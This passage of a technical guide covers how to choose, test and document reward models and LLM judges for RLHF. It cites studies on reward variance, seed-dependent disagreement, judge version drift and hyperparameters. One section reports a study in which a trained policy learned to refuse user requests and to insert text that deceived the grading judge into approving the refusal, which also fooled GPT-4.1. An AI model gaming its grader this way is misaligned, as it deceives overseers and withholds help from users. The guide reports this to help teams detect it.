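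One reason is that accuracy ignores the distance between scores. Suppose one reward model gives four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and another gives them 4.7, 4.9, 5.1 and 5.3. The two models rank the answers identically, so they are equally accurate. The variance of the scores is 5 for the first model and 0.05 for the second. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this quantity, which they call reward variance, over the answers that the policy itself would give to a prompt:

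$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,]=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The right-hand side is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled answers. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the average reward variance at the start of training. A thousandfold cut in variance therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. The result covers policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, in the idealised case of exact gradients and very small steps.

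GRPO, however, divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so the two reward models in the example would produce exactly the same advantages. But the division also magnifies noise in the scores, so a model that barely separates the policy's answers is still a risky choice. Razin and colleagues ran most of their experiments with RLOO, which lacks this division, and report that the implications also hold for GRPO.

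In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models and used another strong reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human preferences. One of the reward models ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did, but with smaller gaps between scores. Despite its perfect accuracy, it improved the policy more slowly than much less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, the improvement in the ArmoRM score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including the one built to have low variance, and Razin and colleagues caution that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with improvement.

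In Razin and colleagues' experiments, a reward model trained only on the policy's own answers correctly ranked 66% of pairs of such answers and 63% of pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. For a reward model trained only on UltraFeedback, the figures were 59% and 76%. Shortlisting with a benchmark built from other models' answers would favour the second reward model, yet reward models with this profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Razin and colleagues also tried four public reward models on several policies, and the best choice varied from policy to policy.

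Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors do no harm to policy gradient training and a few help. It proposes measures that weight each error by the harm it does. These usually predict results after RLHF better than accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

Malik and colleagues found that a high-scoring reward model can also fail when it is built on a different model from the policy. Their policy was Tülu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Reward models built on Meta's assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B got some of the highest benchmark scores in the study but often failed to improve the Tülu policy, and trying a second KL penalty setting didn't fix this. Results also dropped, though less sharply, when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. They advise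 using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train a new one from one's own checkpoint, instead of downloading the finished weights.

Neither running example follows that advice. Rufus-Air trains a GLM policy with a Qwen3 reward model, and Nemotron-Cascade trains Qwen3 policies with a Qwen2.5 reward model. RLHF still improved ArenaHard results in both pipelines. Rufus-Air's hard-prompt score on the benchmark's second version rose from 83.1 to 89.1. Malik and colleagues tested only one 8-billion-parameter policy with one algorithm, so their result may not generalize. A mismatch between policy and reward model is a good reason to run a pilot but not enough to rule a candidate out.

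### Checking scores on the training prompts

These problems appear in the policy's own answers, which no public benchmark contains. A team can sample about eight answers from the starting policy for each of a few hundred training prompts and score them with every candidate reward model. The spread of scores within each prompt shows whether a candidate separates the answers. The scores need a common scale before their spreads are compared, because doubling every score quadruples the variance. The team should then read the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, since a wide spread isn't useful if it mostly reflects answer length.

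Rufus-Air shows why the prompts and the reward model need testing together. Chang and colleagues considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts. They removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses, then scored the remaining pairs with the Skywork model.

| Dataset | Original examples | Examples kept | Mean score, preferred | Mean score, rejected | Mean tokens, preferred | Mean tokens, rejected |
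|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 84,402 | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 1,055 | 624 |
| HelpSteer3 | 38,459 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 439 | 373 |
| HH-RLHF | 112,052 | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 79 | 73 |

The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses is easier to interpret than the absolute scores. The zero of the scale can differ from prompt to prompt, so the absolute scores don't show which dataset is best. The gap is 6.65 for HelpSteer3, 4.98 for Arena and 4.18 for HH-RLHF, so on this evidence the Skywork model separates preferred from rejected responses best on HelpSteer3.

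Training led to a different conclusion, because HelpSteer3 prompts damaged the model's other abilities. This was the first of three negative findings. Chang and colleagues attribute it to instructions that the reward model could not score consistently once the policy was writing the responses. They finally chose HH-RLHF, which had the smallest gap and the shortest responses. The scores in the table are for responses written by other models, so they have the same weakness as benchmark scores.

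HelpSteer3 is generally a reasonable source of prompts. Wang and colleagues used a collection that includes it both to train their reward model and to supply RLHF prompts.

The second negative finding is that training on the full, unfiltered HH-RLHF set noticeably damaged other abilities, above all coding and instruction following. Chang and colleagues therefore introduced the filter, which removes about a third of the examples. A team reproducing the pipeline could easily miss this step, because the filter checks the responses while the RLHF stage uses only the prompts. The team would then train on all 112,052 prompts. Chang and colleagues do not explain the effect, but perhaps prompts with broken responses tend to be broken themselves.

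Third, they found that the Skywork model had difficulty with instruction-following and agentic prompts, and they left those prompts out. None of the three findings covers how the Arena prompts performed.

### Running a pilot

A pilot can compare reward models of different sizes, as Wang and colleagues did. They trained AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, an earlier NVIDIA reasoning model, using the same RLHF recipe with reward models ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest and largest reward models scored only three points apart on RewardBench.

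The policies differed more than that. The 72B reward model gave the best ArenaHard results under style control, a statistical adjustment that separates an answer's content from features such as length. With the 7B reward model, much of the apparent gain came from style. One policy trained with it scored 50.8 on ArenaHard and 45.8 after the adjustment. The training curves support this, since the 7B model's rewards rose as answers got longer, while lengths stayed much steadier with the 72B model.

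The larger reward model also helped with tasks outside this stage's training. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was about 3 points higher with the 72B model than with the 7B one, but coding results differed by less than 1 point. Wang and colleagues average their main AIME results over 64 attempts per problem, which reduces evaluation noise, but the comparison does not show how much the result would vary between training runs.

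A rising reward during the pilot is weak evidence that the policy is improving. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models with similar scores on three benchmarks. Each was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same settings, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average over general, science, coding and instruction-following tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the reward model but collapsed with RRM-32B.

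During the RLHF stage of Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues tracked answer length, other benchmarks, and the reward on ArenaHard prompts that were not in the training set. The new prompts can reveal overfitting to the training prompts, but the same Skywork model scored both sets, so an error that the policy had learned to exploit could raise both reward curves. The other benchmarks are a more independent check, and they changed by at most 1.3 points. AIME 2024 fell from 85.0 to 83.75, and AIME 2025 stayed at 90.0.

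A pilot can also be too short. Chang and colleagues released the checkpoint from iteration 29, whereas Nemotron-Cascade's RLHF stage runs for about 800 steps. One of Wang and colleagues' runs with the 7B reward model was stable for 350 steps before it collapsed, so a 50-step pilot would have missed the collapse. They needed extra stabilising settings to train for longer. The pilot should cover a good part of the planned run, or the team should continue the same checks throughout the full run.

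### Reward models that differ only in their seed

A team that cannot get the original reward model may try to retrain it from the published data and settings. The retrained model can match the original on test data and still reward different answers.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed this with T5, an older family of language models. They pretrained five copies that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out preference data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

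The reward models agreed less when choosing among a policy's answers. Two models from different pretraining seeds picked different best answers from 16 candidates more than half the time. RLHF increased the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty, because the policy moved towards answers unlike any in the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification: the preference data do not determine how the reward model should score such answers. The trained policy ends up fitted to the particular reward model used to train it.

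The pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed. This makes a reward model easier to reproduce, because a second team normally starts from the same public backbone and can only introduce differences in fine-tuning.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) later found that those differences can still be large. They used RewardBench to compare ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings. The ten scores for a typical preferred answer had a variance of more than 3.8, or a standard deviation of about two points. Because a constant shift between models would be harmless, they also checked the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores, which varied substantially too.

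The ten models, however, shared one frozen Gemma 2B backbone and differed only in the output layer, which has 2,048 weights. Their disagreement could be smaller or larger than that between reward models trained separately from start to finish. It could be larger because fitting such a layer to fixed features has essentially one best solution, so some of the variation may disappear with longer training. Neither experiment used reward models as large as those in current pipelines.

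Averaging several reward models helps to some extent. In best-of-N sampling on the Reddit task, a group of five reward models with different pretraining seeds produced summaries that beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 85% for a single model. But the models in a group can share a bias. In a dialogue task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were formatted as lists, but after RLHF with the group, about 50% of the policy's answers were.

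A record should contain both the reward model's original weights and the recipe for training it. For a rebuild, the original weights are much better than a recipe for making similar ones. Malik and colleagues' advice to take the recipe applies when a team wants a good reward model for a new policy and has no earlier result to match.

### What to record

The table lists the fields that another team needs in order to reproduce the scores.

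| Field | What to write down | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Full model name, revision and a checksum of the files | Four Skywork-Reward-V2 models range from 74.7 to 84.1 on RewardBench 2 |
| Training data | Datasets, filters, and the prompts behind any synthetic pairs | Shows which prompts the reward model has seen, and allows retraining |
| Training settings | Backbone, seed, learning rate, batch size, number of epochs | Retraining with other settings gives a different scorer |
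| Chat template | The exact text around the prompt and answer, including any thinking mode | Thinking mode cost Qwen3-14B 45 points |
| Part scored | The whole response or only the final answer | Decides whether the reasoning can affect the reward |
| Unfinished responses | Whether to score, penalise or exclude them | Changes the pressure on length |
| Score transformation | Every normalisation, limit and penalty, in order | Changes the advantages |
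| Length penalty | Threshold, slope and the scores it applies to | Can depend on the arbitrary zero |
| Scoring software | Library versions, numerical precision, batch size, truncation and padding | Can reverse close comparisons |

Wang and colleagues' account of their training data shows how much detail a record needs. Of their 82,000 pairs, 10,000 came from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3, after they removed pairs that annotators had rated as equal, and they generated the rest. To do this, they had a language model rewrite each prompt to be slightly off-topic. The stronger of two DeepSeek models answered the rewritten prompt, and they used its fluent but irrelevant answer as the rejected response. The preferred response was the weaker model's answer to the original prompt. Wang and colleagues also published the prompt they used for the rewriting, without which the synthetic pairs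 would be hard to recreate.

Training settings need the same care because there is no safe default. Wang and colleagues got their best results with one epoch (one pass through the data), a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models and found that a second epoch sometimes helped, with eight of their eighteen best models trained for two epochs.

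For policies that reason before answering, Wang and colleagues remove the reasoning and send only the final answer to the reward model. If the policy reaches its 12,000-token limit before it finishes reasoning, they send the whole unfinished text instead. Such text usually gets a low score because the reward model's training data contained nothing like it, and this discourages long reasoning. Because the penalty depends on that training data, a reproduction with a different reward model might lose it. A reproduction that excluded unfinished responses would also lose it.

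A record should include the exact value of each penalty, because another team could not reproduce its effect from a note such as "a penalty for mixing languages". When a prompt is entirely in English and the response contains another language, Wang and colleagues replace the response's score with 10 less than the lowest score in the batch. Suppose seven answers in a group of eight score 1 to 7, the eighth mixes languages, and the lowest score in the batch is −3. The eighth answer then scores −13 and has an advantage of −2.35, while the advantages of the other seven range from −0.14 to 0.81. If the eighth answer had scored an ordinary 4, those seven advantages would have ranged from −1.5 to 1.5. The penalty shrinks the differences between acceptable answers to less than a third of what they would otherwise have been.

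Rufus-Air's length penalty applies only to positive scores, so reproducing it also requires keeping the reward model's original zero point. Suppose an overlong answer scores 3 and the penalty takes off 1. A second reward model with the same preferences, but with every score 5 points lower, would give that answer −2, and the penalty would not apply. This matters in practice because the Skywork model's average score is −4.23 even for the preferred HH-RLHF responses.

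Software can change the scores even when every other field is right. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a user who ran one reward model on one dataset three times, changing only the batch size, and got accuracies of 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0%. The difference between the lowest and highest is about 50 of the 985 comparisons in the test set.

The investigation found several causes. The user had the wrong chat template. For another model, the software truncated long inputs at the end, which removed the final token, where the score is read. Some public reward models had several outputs instead of one, so it was unclear which was the reward. One architecture gave five identical inputs in the same batch scores between −1.98 and −2.74. Turning truncation off and padding short inputs on the left reduced the variation but did not remove it, and Interconnects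 concludes that an error of 1% to 3% is unavoidable in most accuracy results. Even a much stronger model's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 77.6% as the batch size increased from 1 to 20.

Accuracy was a poor way to detect the template mistake. In Interconnects' re-test, the first model's accuracy was 45% to 46% with the correct template and 46% to 48% with the wrong one, so the mistake looked like a slight improvement. It was obvious in the reward scores, which averaged 3.6 for preferred answers with the correct template and 2.7 with the wrong one. Changing the batch size moved either average by about 0.01 or less. A record should therefore include a few dozen prompts and answers with their exact scores from the original reward model. Another team can score the same examples before training and find a wrong template, a missing token or the wrong weights within minutes.

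## Choosing an LLM judge and recording it

An LLM judge needs a capable language model and grading instructions, but no preference data. The instructions and the program that turns the judge's reply into a number each affect the reward as much as the model does. Another team that copies only the model's name will probably get different rewards.

### From a reply to a reward

*Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on changes in judges' scores, prints a typical grading prompt. The prompt tells the judge to act as a strict evaluator, score a response from 0 to 4 on each item of a rubric, and reply with only a JSON object, which is structured text that a program can read. The user's prompt and the response come after these instructions. For a task with a known answer, the team would also include that answer for reference.

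A harsher version of the prompt reserves a score of 4 for flawless work and tells the judge to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. The paper uses this version to imitate a silent change in grading policy, because the model and the scale stay the same.

Whole-number scores often produce ties, and GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had judges score answers from 0 to 9 and used the expected score as the reward:

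$$r=\sum_{x=0}^{9} x\,p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the judge assigns to the score $x$. Suppose the judge scores two answers and gives 7 a probability of 60% for both, with the remaining 40% on 8 for the first answer and on 6 for the second. The most likely score is 7 for both, but their rewards are 7.4 and 6.6. This method needs the judge's token probabilities, which a team always has if it runs the model itself.

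A judge can also compare answers in pairs. Each answer's reward is then the share of the other answers in its group that it beats. Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 judgments, instead of eight when each answer is scored separately. Liu and colleagues found that training with pairwise comparisons took about six times as long on the same hardware.

Some of the judge's replies will be unreadable. When Liu and colleagues trained judges to reason before scoring, the judges initially produced repetitive or endless text 5% to 10% of the time. Further training cut this to less than 1%. If the judge would give four equally good answers a 7, but one call fails and the software records a 0, the advantages are 0.5 for three of the answers and −1.5 for the fourth. The policy then learns to avoid an answer as good as the others. Retrying the call is safer, as is dropping the rollout from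 its group if the retry fails, as Chang and colleagues do when a coding sandbox breaks.

A hidden fallback rule can also distort a comparison between judging methods. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, let pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. Accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But their software counted an unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A, and it saved neither the raw replies nor a record of which ones were unreadable, so they can't say how much of the gain came from debate.

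### Testing candidates before training

A team can compare candidate judges with four checks, all on responses that the starting policy wrote for the task.

**Agreement with people.** To choose a judge, it helps to have people label a few hundred responses and compare their labels with each judge's. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute because the ranking of judges changes from one to the next. Yang and colleagues found that a different judge ranked first on each of three datasets of paired answers. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Skywork-Critic-70B, a specialised judge, scored 90.5% on RewardBench but only 65.8% on JudgeBench, a harder test of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Labels are also useful for adapting a judge. With 200 to 500 examples for each benchmark, Qian and colleagues raised their own 14-billion-parameter judge from 74.5% to 77.9%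 on JudgeBench.

Judges that correlate similarly with human scores can differ greatly in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve judges grade student essays, including a Portuguese set on a scale of 0 to 1,000. All twelve correlated with the human scores about equally well (0.47 to 0.56), yet the harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points on average. GRPO removes a constant difference in severity when it subtracts the group mean, but the difference matters if the reward has a pass mark or the team adds the judge's score to other rewards.

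Grading every response at least twice, with the judge settings planned for training, shows how much of a score is noise. GRPO can amplify this noise when it divides by the standard deviation. Averaging several votes reduces the noise but does little about errors that the judge repeats. In Sunkavalli's study, one or two calls were enough for a fairly repeatable score, but more calls did not bring the judge's accuracy up to that of a second trained human. Yang and colleagues took five votes from Qwen3-1.7B on a set of adversarial comparisons and raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the votes shared most of their errors.

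The team should check that the judge gives low scores to deliberately bad answers, including an empty answer, a fluent answer to a different question, a needless refusal, and an answer that praises itself or addresses the grader. For a judge that compares pairs, the team should also swap the order of the answers and pad one with harmless text to see whether the verdict changes. On the same adversarial set, swapping the order changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and still changed 14.7% of those from MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger model.

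The number of judge calls is the number of rollouts multiplied by the votes per rollout, and by the number of rubric conditions if each has its own call. Judges that reason at length cost more per call. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that averaged 982 tokens of reasoning per verdict, compared with 43 for a version trained to reason briefly. They used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for the judge.

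### What happened when policies trained against reasoning judges

A March 2026 study by Liu and colleagues shows how little these checks can reveal about training. Reasoning judges, which write out their thinking before giving a score, usually do better on benchmarks than non-reasoning judges, which give the score directly. The study tested whether they also train better policies.

The team used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as a "gold-standard" judge and treated its scores as ground truth. They used its scores on about 164,000 examples to train smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the non-reasoning judges to predict the score. They trained the main reasoning judges first to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and scores, then with reinforcement learning. The team used these judges to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,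 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

The table compares six of the judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' later scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
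| Qwen3-14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Low |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | High |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement was among those that led to reward hacking. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges earned scores close to the maximum of 9 from the judge they were trained with, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. A larger non-reasoning judge only delayed this decline, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

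The high scores in the last two rows are misleading. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused the user's request and added text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. Its scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, probably when it learned this strategy. The team rewrote gpt-oss-120b's grading prompt several times to guard against such outputs, without success.

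The strategy also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, just above DeepSeek-R1's 89.2%, but only 39.1% on the hard-prompt section. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. It also relied on deceptive text.

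This may be because judges that imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning also inherit its weaknesses, so the same outputs can fool both. The result with GPT-4.1 suggests that unrelated models share some of these weaknesses. The policies that started from the two Qwen models did worse on Arena-Hard, so the effect also depends on the policy.

A second judge from another developer is therefore useful but not sufficient. People also need to read samples of the policy's answers throughout training, especially after a sudden jump in reward. A bad-answer test written before training would not contain exploits that the policy learns during training, so the team should add each new exploit to the test and rerun it.

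### The search judge in Rufus-Air

The judge in Rufus-Air's search stage has an easier task, because it can compare each final answer with a known one. Chang and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, because the judge had to grade up to 512 trajectories at every step (16 attempts at each of 32 questions). The reward also depends on the penalty for running out of budget, the requirement of two successful tool calls, and the share of malformed tool calls, which reduces the reward proportionally, by at most half.

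Suppose a question asks for five names, the policy finds four, and the judge gives partial credit of 0.8. If a fifth of the tool calls were malformed, the reduction has two plausible interpretations, and a line of code would show which is right. The multiplier could fall linearly from 1 to 0.5 as the malformed share rises from 0 to 1, giving a multiplier of 0.9 and a reward of 0.72. It could also equal the share of well-formed calls, with a minimum of 0.5, giving a multiplier of 0.8 and a reward of 0.64.

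A reward should not contain a positive term that a wrong answer can earn. Chang and colleagues removed one such term, a bonus for boxing an answer. If every rollout in a group is wrong, this bonus gives a boxed guess the highest reward in the group and therefore a positive advantage.

The same judge, Qwen3-32B, also helped choose the training questions. Chang and colleagues first removed questions that the policy could answer without tools, which left roughly 27,000. The policy tried each one eight times, the judge graded the attempts, and the team kept questions with one to three correct answers. This filtering required about 220,000 trajectories, compared with about 20,000 for the 40 steps of training. A team that used a harsher judge would therefore get different training questions as well as different rewards.

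For evaluation, Chang and colleagues changed both the judge and the search service. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 grading, the stage added 3.0 points on BrowseComp, 5.4 on Seal-0 and 3.4 on HLE-Verified, three benchmarks of hard questions that the policy answers by searching the web. The policy is therefore unlikely to have made these gains by exploiting quirks of Qwen3-32B. Their account of the stage omits the training judge's prompt and sampling settings, so another team would have to write its own prompt and check it against the published training curves.

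### Retirement and version changes

Both Rufus-Air and the study by Liu and colleagues used hosted judges, which run on a provider's servers, for some of their published scores. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page and OpenAI's equivalent page.

| Judge | What it graded | Notice | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Rufus-Air on Arena-Hard | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 |
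| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Rufus-Air on search benchmarks | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | Liu and colleagues' policies on Arena-Hard | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |

Anthropic had already retired the first of these from its own platforms when the Rufus-Air report appeared in September. Amazon Bedrock and Google's service set their own retirement dates, so a model Anthropic has retired may remain available there for a while. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice and acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparisons. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again. OpenAI's policy is to give six months' notice for generally available models, although it gave three months for GPT-4.1.

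Requests for a retired model return an error message, but a provider can also reroute requests to another model without producing one. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and since 8 October it has automatically sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A training script that names the older model will keep running with a different judge. Names such as "gemini-flash-latest" are even less stable, since Google changed the model behind that one in January and again in May.

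Sampling settings and stored prompts can disappear too. Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings from the API version dated 21 October 2026, and Google deprecated the same three in July. OpenAI scheduled its stored, reusable prompts for shutdown on 30 November, so a record that identifies a judge's prompt only by its OpenAI ID is now of little use.

Three studies from 2026 measured how much scores change when one version of a judge replaces another. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score machine-learning research proposals. They fixed each version's weights, so only the change of version and sampling noise could alter the scores.

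| Change of judge | Average change in score, in standard deviations | Top 30% of proposals that changed | Part of that change beyond the noise of regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be zero) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

In the worst failure, which doesn't show in the averages, the newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote a specific justification for each. A paraphrased prompt restored some of the variation in scores, and the same model graded code reviews without this problem.

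Zhang and Yang distinguish between a shift in all of a judge's scores, a change in how it orders the answers, and a loss of its ability to tell them apart. In GRPO, a uniform shift cancels out within each group, but a change in order rewards different answers. When a judge can't tell answers apart, the rewards in a group may all be equal, and the policy learns nothing from that group. If a judge independently gives each answer the same fixed score with 93% probability, this happens in 56% of groups of eight.

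Hosted judges change as well. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of judge versions on Amazon Bedrock, and severity shifted in all five, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five pairs, which refuted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity changes but agreement stays the same. One of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable halfway through the study.

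A newer version is not reliably better either. Yang and colleagues tested MiniMax's hosted models on four datasets and found no significant change in accuracy from one release to the next.

All three studies compare versions with different names, so they are not evidence that providers alter a model while keeping the same dated name. A user of a hosted model has no direct way to rule that out, and the usual precaution is to grade a fixed set of answers at regular intervals. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes. Zhang and Yang recommend a larger audit of about 200 calls before replacing a judge. They advise rejecting the new judge if more than half its scores fall on one value, and regrading everything if the two versions' rankings agree with each other less than either version's rankings agree across repeated runs. If only the average has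 moved, the team can adjust the scores. Zhang and Yang chose their thresholds after seeing some of their data, so other teams should treat the thresholds as a starting point.

### Open weights or a hosted model

An open-weight judge suits the training reward better, because anyone who repeats the training needs a judge that still works. The weights don't expire, and the team can control the sampling settings, read the token probabilities and fine-tune the judge for the task. The loss of quality may be small. Qian and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter judge beat every other model they tested on four benchmarks, including several with 70 billion parameters, and Plesner and colleagues' policies did well with an inexpensive open judge.

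A stronger hosted judge may be worth using for difficult material, because a small judge may be unable to tell a subtle error from a correct answer. Qian and colleagues' comparison did not include the leading closed models. Across the eight judges that Yang and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often when the order of the answers changed (a correlation of −0.96). With a hosted judge, the team also doesn't have to run a second set of machines. However, deceptive outputs still misled GPT-4.1, a strong judge, in Liu and colleagues' study.

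For most teams, it makes sense to combine a hosted model with an open-weight judge. A strong hosted model can label a fixed set of responses once, alongside the human labels, and the team can publish those labels permanently. It can then choose or fine-tune an open-weight judge to match them and use that judge in training. If no open judge comes close on the task's own responses, a hosted one may be worth the risk, but the team should then expect others to rebuild the stage with a different judge. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a paper on the validity of judge-based evaluation, similarly concludes that researchers using hosted models must keep revalidating their methods because they can't count on access to a particular version.

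### What to record

| Field | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model | Weights with their revision and checksum, or the provider's full dated name; any thinking mode or reasoning effort |
| Service | Provider, platform and API version, or the serving software and its version |
| Dates of use | First and last call, for prompt filtering and training separately |
| Prompt | The complete text, including the system message and any examples |
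| Inputs | The reference answer or rubric, and the part of the response or trajectory that the judge sees |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-p, top-k and token limit, or a note that the service does not accept them |
| Votes | Calls per response, how the software combines them, and whether it swaps the order of paired answers |
| Score | The scale, whether the reward is the written or the expected score, and every condition, multiplier and penalty in order |
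| Parser | The code, its treatment of values outside the scale, and the share of replies it could not read |
| Failed calls | Number of retries, treatment of timeouts and refusals, and any fallback score |
| Calibration | Agreement with human labels and on repeated grading, results on bad answers, and the number of responses in each test |
| Fixed test set | Prompts, responses, raw replies and scores |

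The record needs a separate entry for refusals because a hosted judge may decline to grade some material. In *Who Drifted*, a content filter blocked 3 of 1,498 items in one dataset, and the software used those items' earlier scores instead. A new rollout has no earlier score, so a training pipeline needs a different rule for handling refusals.

The rollouts and the judge's raw replies from training are also worth keeping. Sunkavalli stored all 110,571 calls of the essay study word for word, and training Rufus-Air's search stage would produce only about a fifth as many replies. If the original judge becomes unavailable, another team can grade the stored rollouts with a replacement and measure how often the two would have rewarded different answers.

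## Setting and recording hyperparameters for each task

The learning rate, the KL penalty and the advantage formula all affect how far a single score moves the policy, so the best settings depend on how reliable the scores are. A team that copies a stage's settings but uses a different reward model may see training collapse, or may train more cautiously than it needs to.

### Stabilising settings and the reward model

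Wang and colleagues had trouble with early collapse in their first RLHF runs and found that a KL penalty, sequence-level averaging and reward shaping helped. Sequence-level averaging computes the mean loss within each answer and then averages across answers. Token-level averaging instead pools all the tokens, so longer answers count for more. Their reward shaping normalises each group's scores and then applies tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

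The table shows their two comparisons. The step is that of the best checkpoint before any collapse, and LCB stands for LiveCodeBench.

| Reward model | Settings | Step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style control | LCB v5 | LCB v6 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | KL 0.001, token-level | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 50.8 | 47.5 | 64.6 | 52.6 |
| 7B | KL 0.001, sequence-level | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 50.1 | 47.4 | 66.0 | 53.2 |
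| 7B | KL 0.001, sequence-level, shaping | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 50.8 | 48.0 | 65.1 | 51.2 |
| 72B | KL 0.001, sequence-level, shaping | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 68.6 | 65.7 | 86.2 | 73.8 |
| 72B | No KL, token-level | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 68.5 | 65.9 | 86.3 | 75.0 |

With the 7B reward model, sequence-level averaging and shaping extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. The policy improved little over the last 400 of those steps, with ArenaHard rising by two points while the style-controlled score fell slightly and AIME 2025 fell by two points. All three runs used the same KL coefficient, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of the KL penalty, although Wang and colleagues say that adding one helped when training collapsed early.

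With the 72B reward model, removing all three measures changed no score by more than 1.3 points, and five of the six scores rose. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures only when training shows signs of instability. They removed all three at once, so harm from one measure could have hidden a benefit from another.

The policy also differed between the two comparisons. The 7B reward model was used to train AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, and the 72B one to train the much stronger unified 8B model, so the table alone can't show whether the larger reward model or the stronger policy made the measures unnecessary. The earlier comparison of reward models on a single policy suggests it was the reward model, because answer lengths stayed much steadier with the 72B one.

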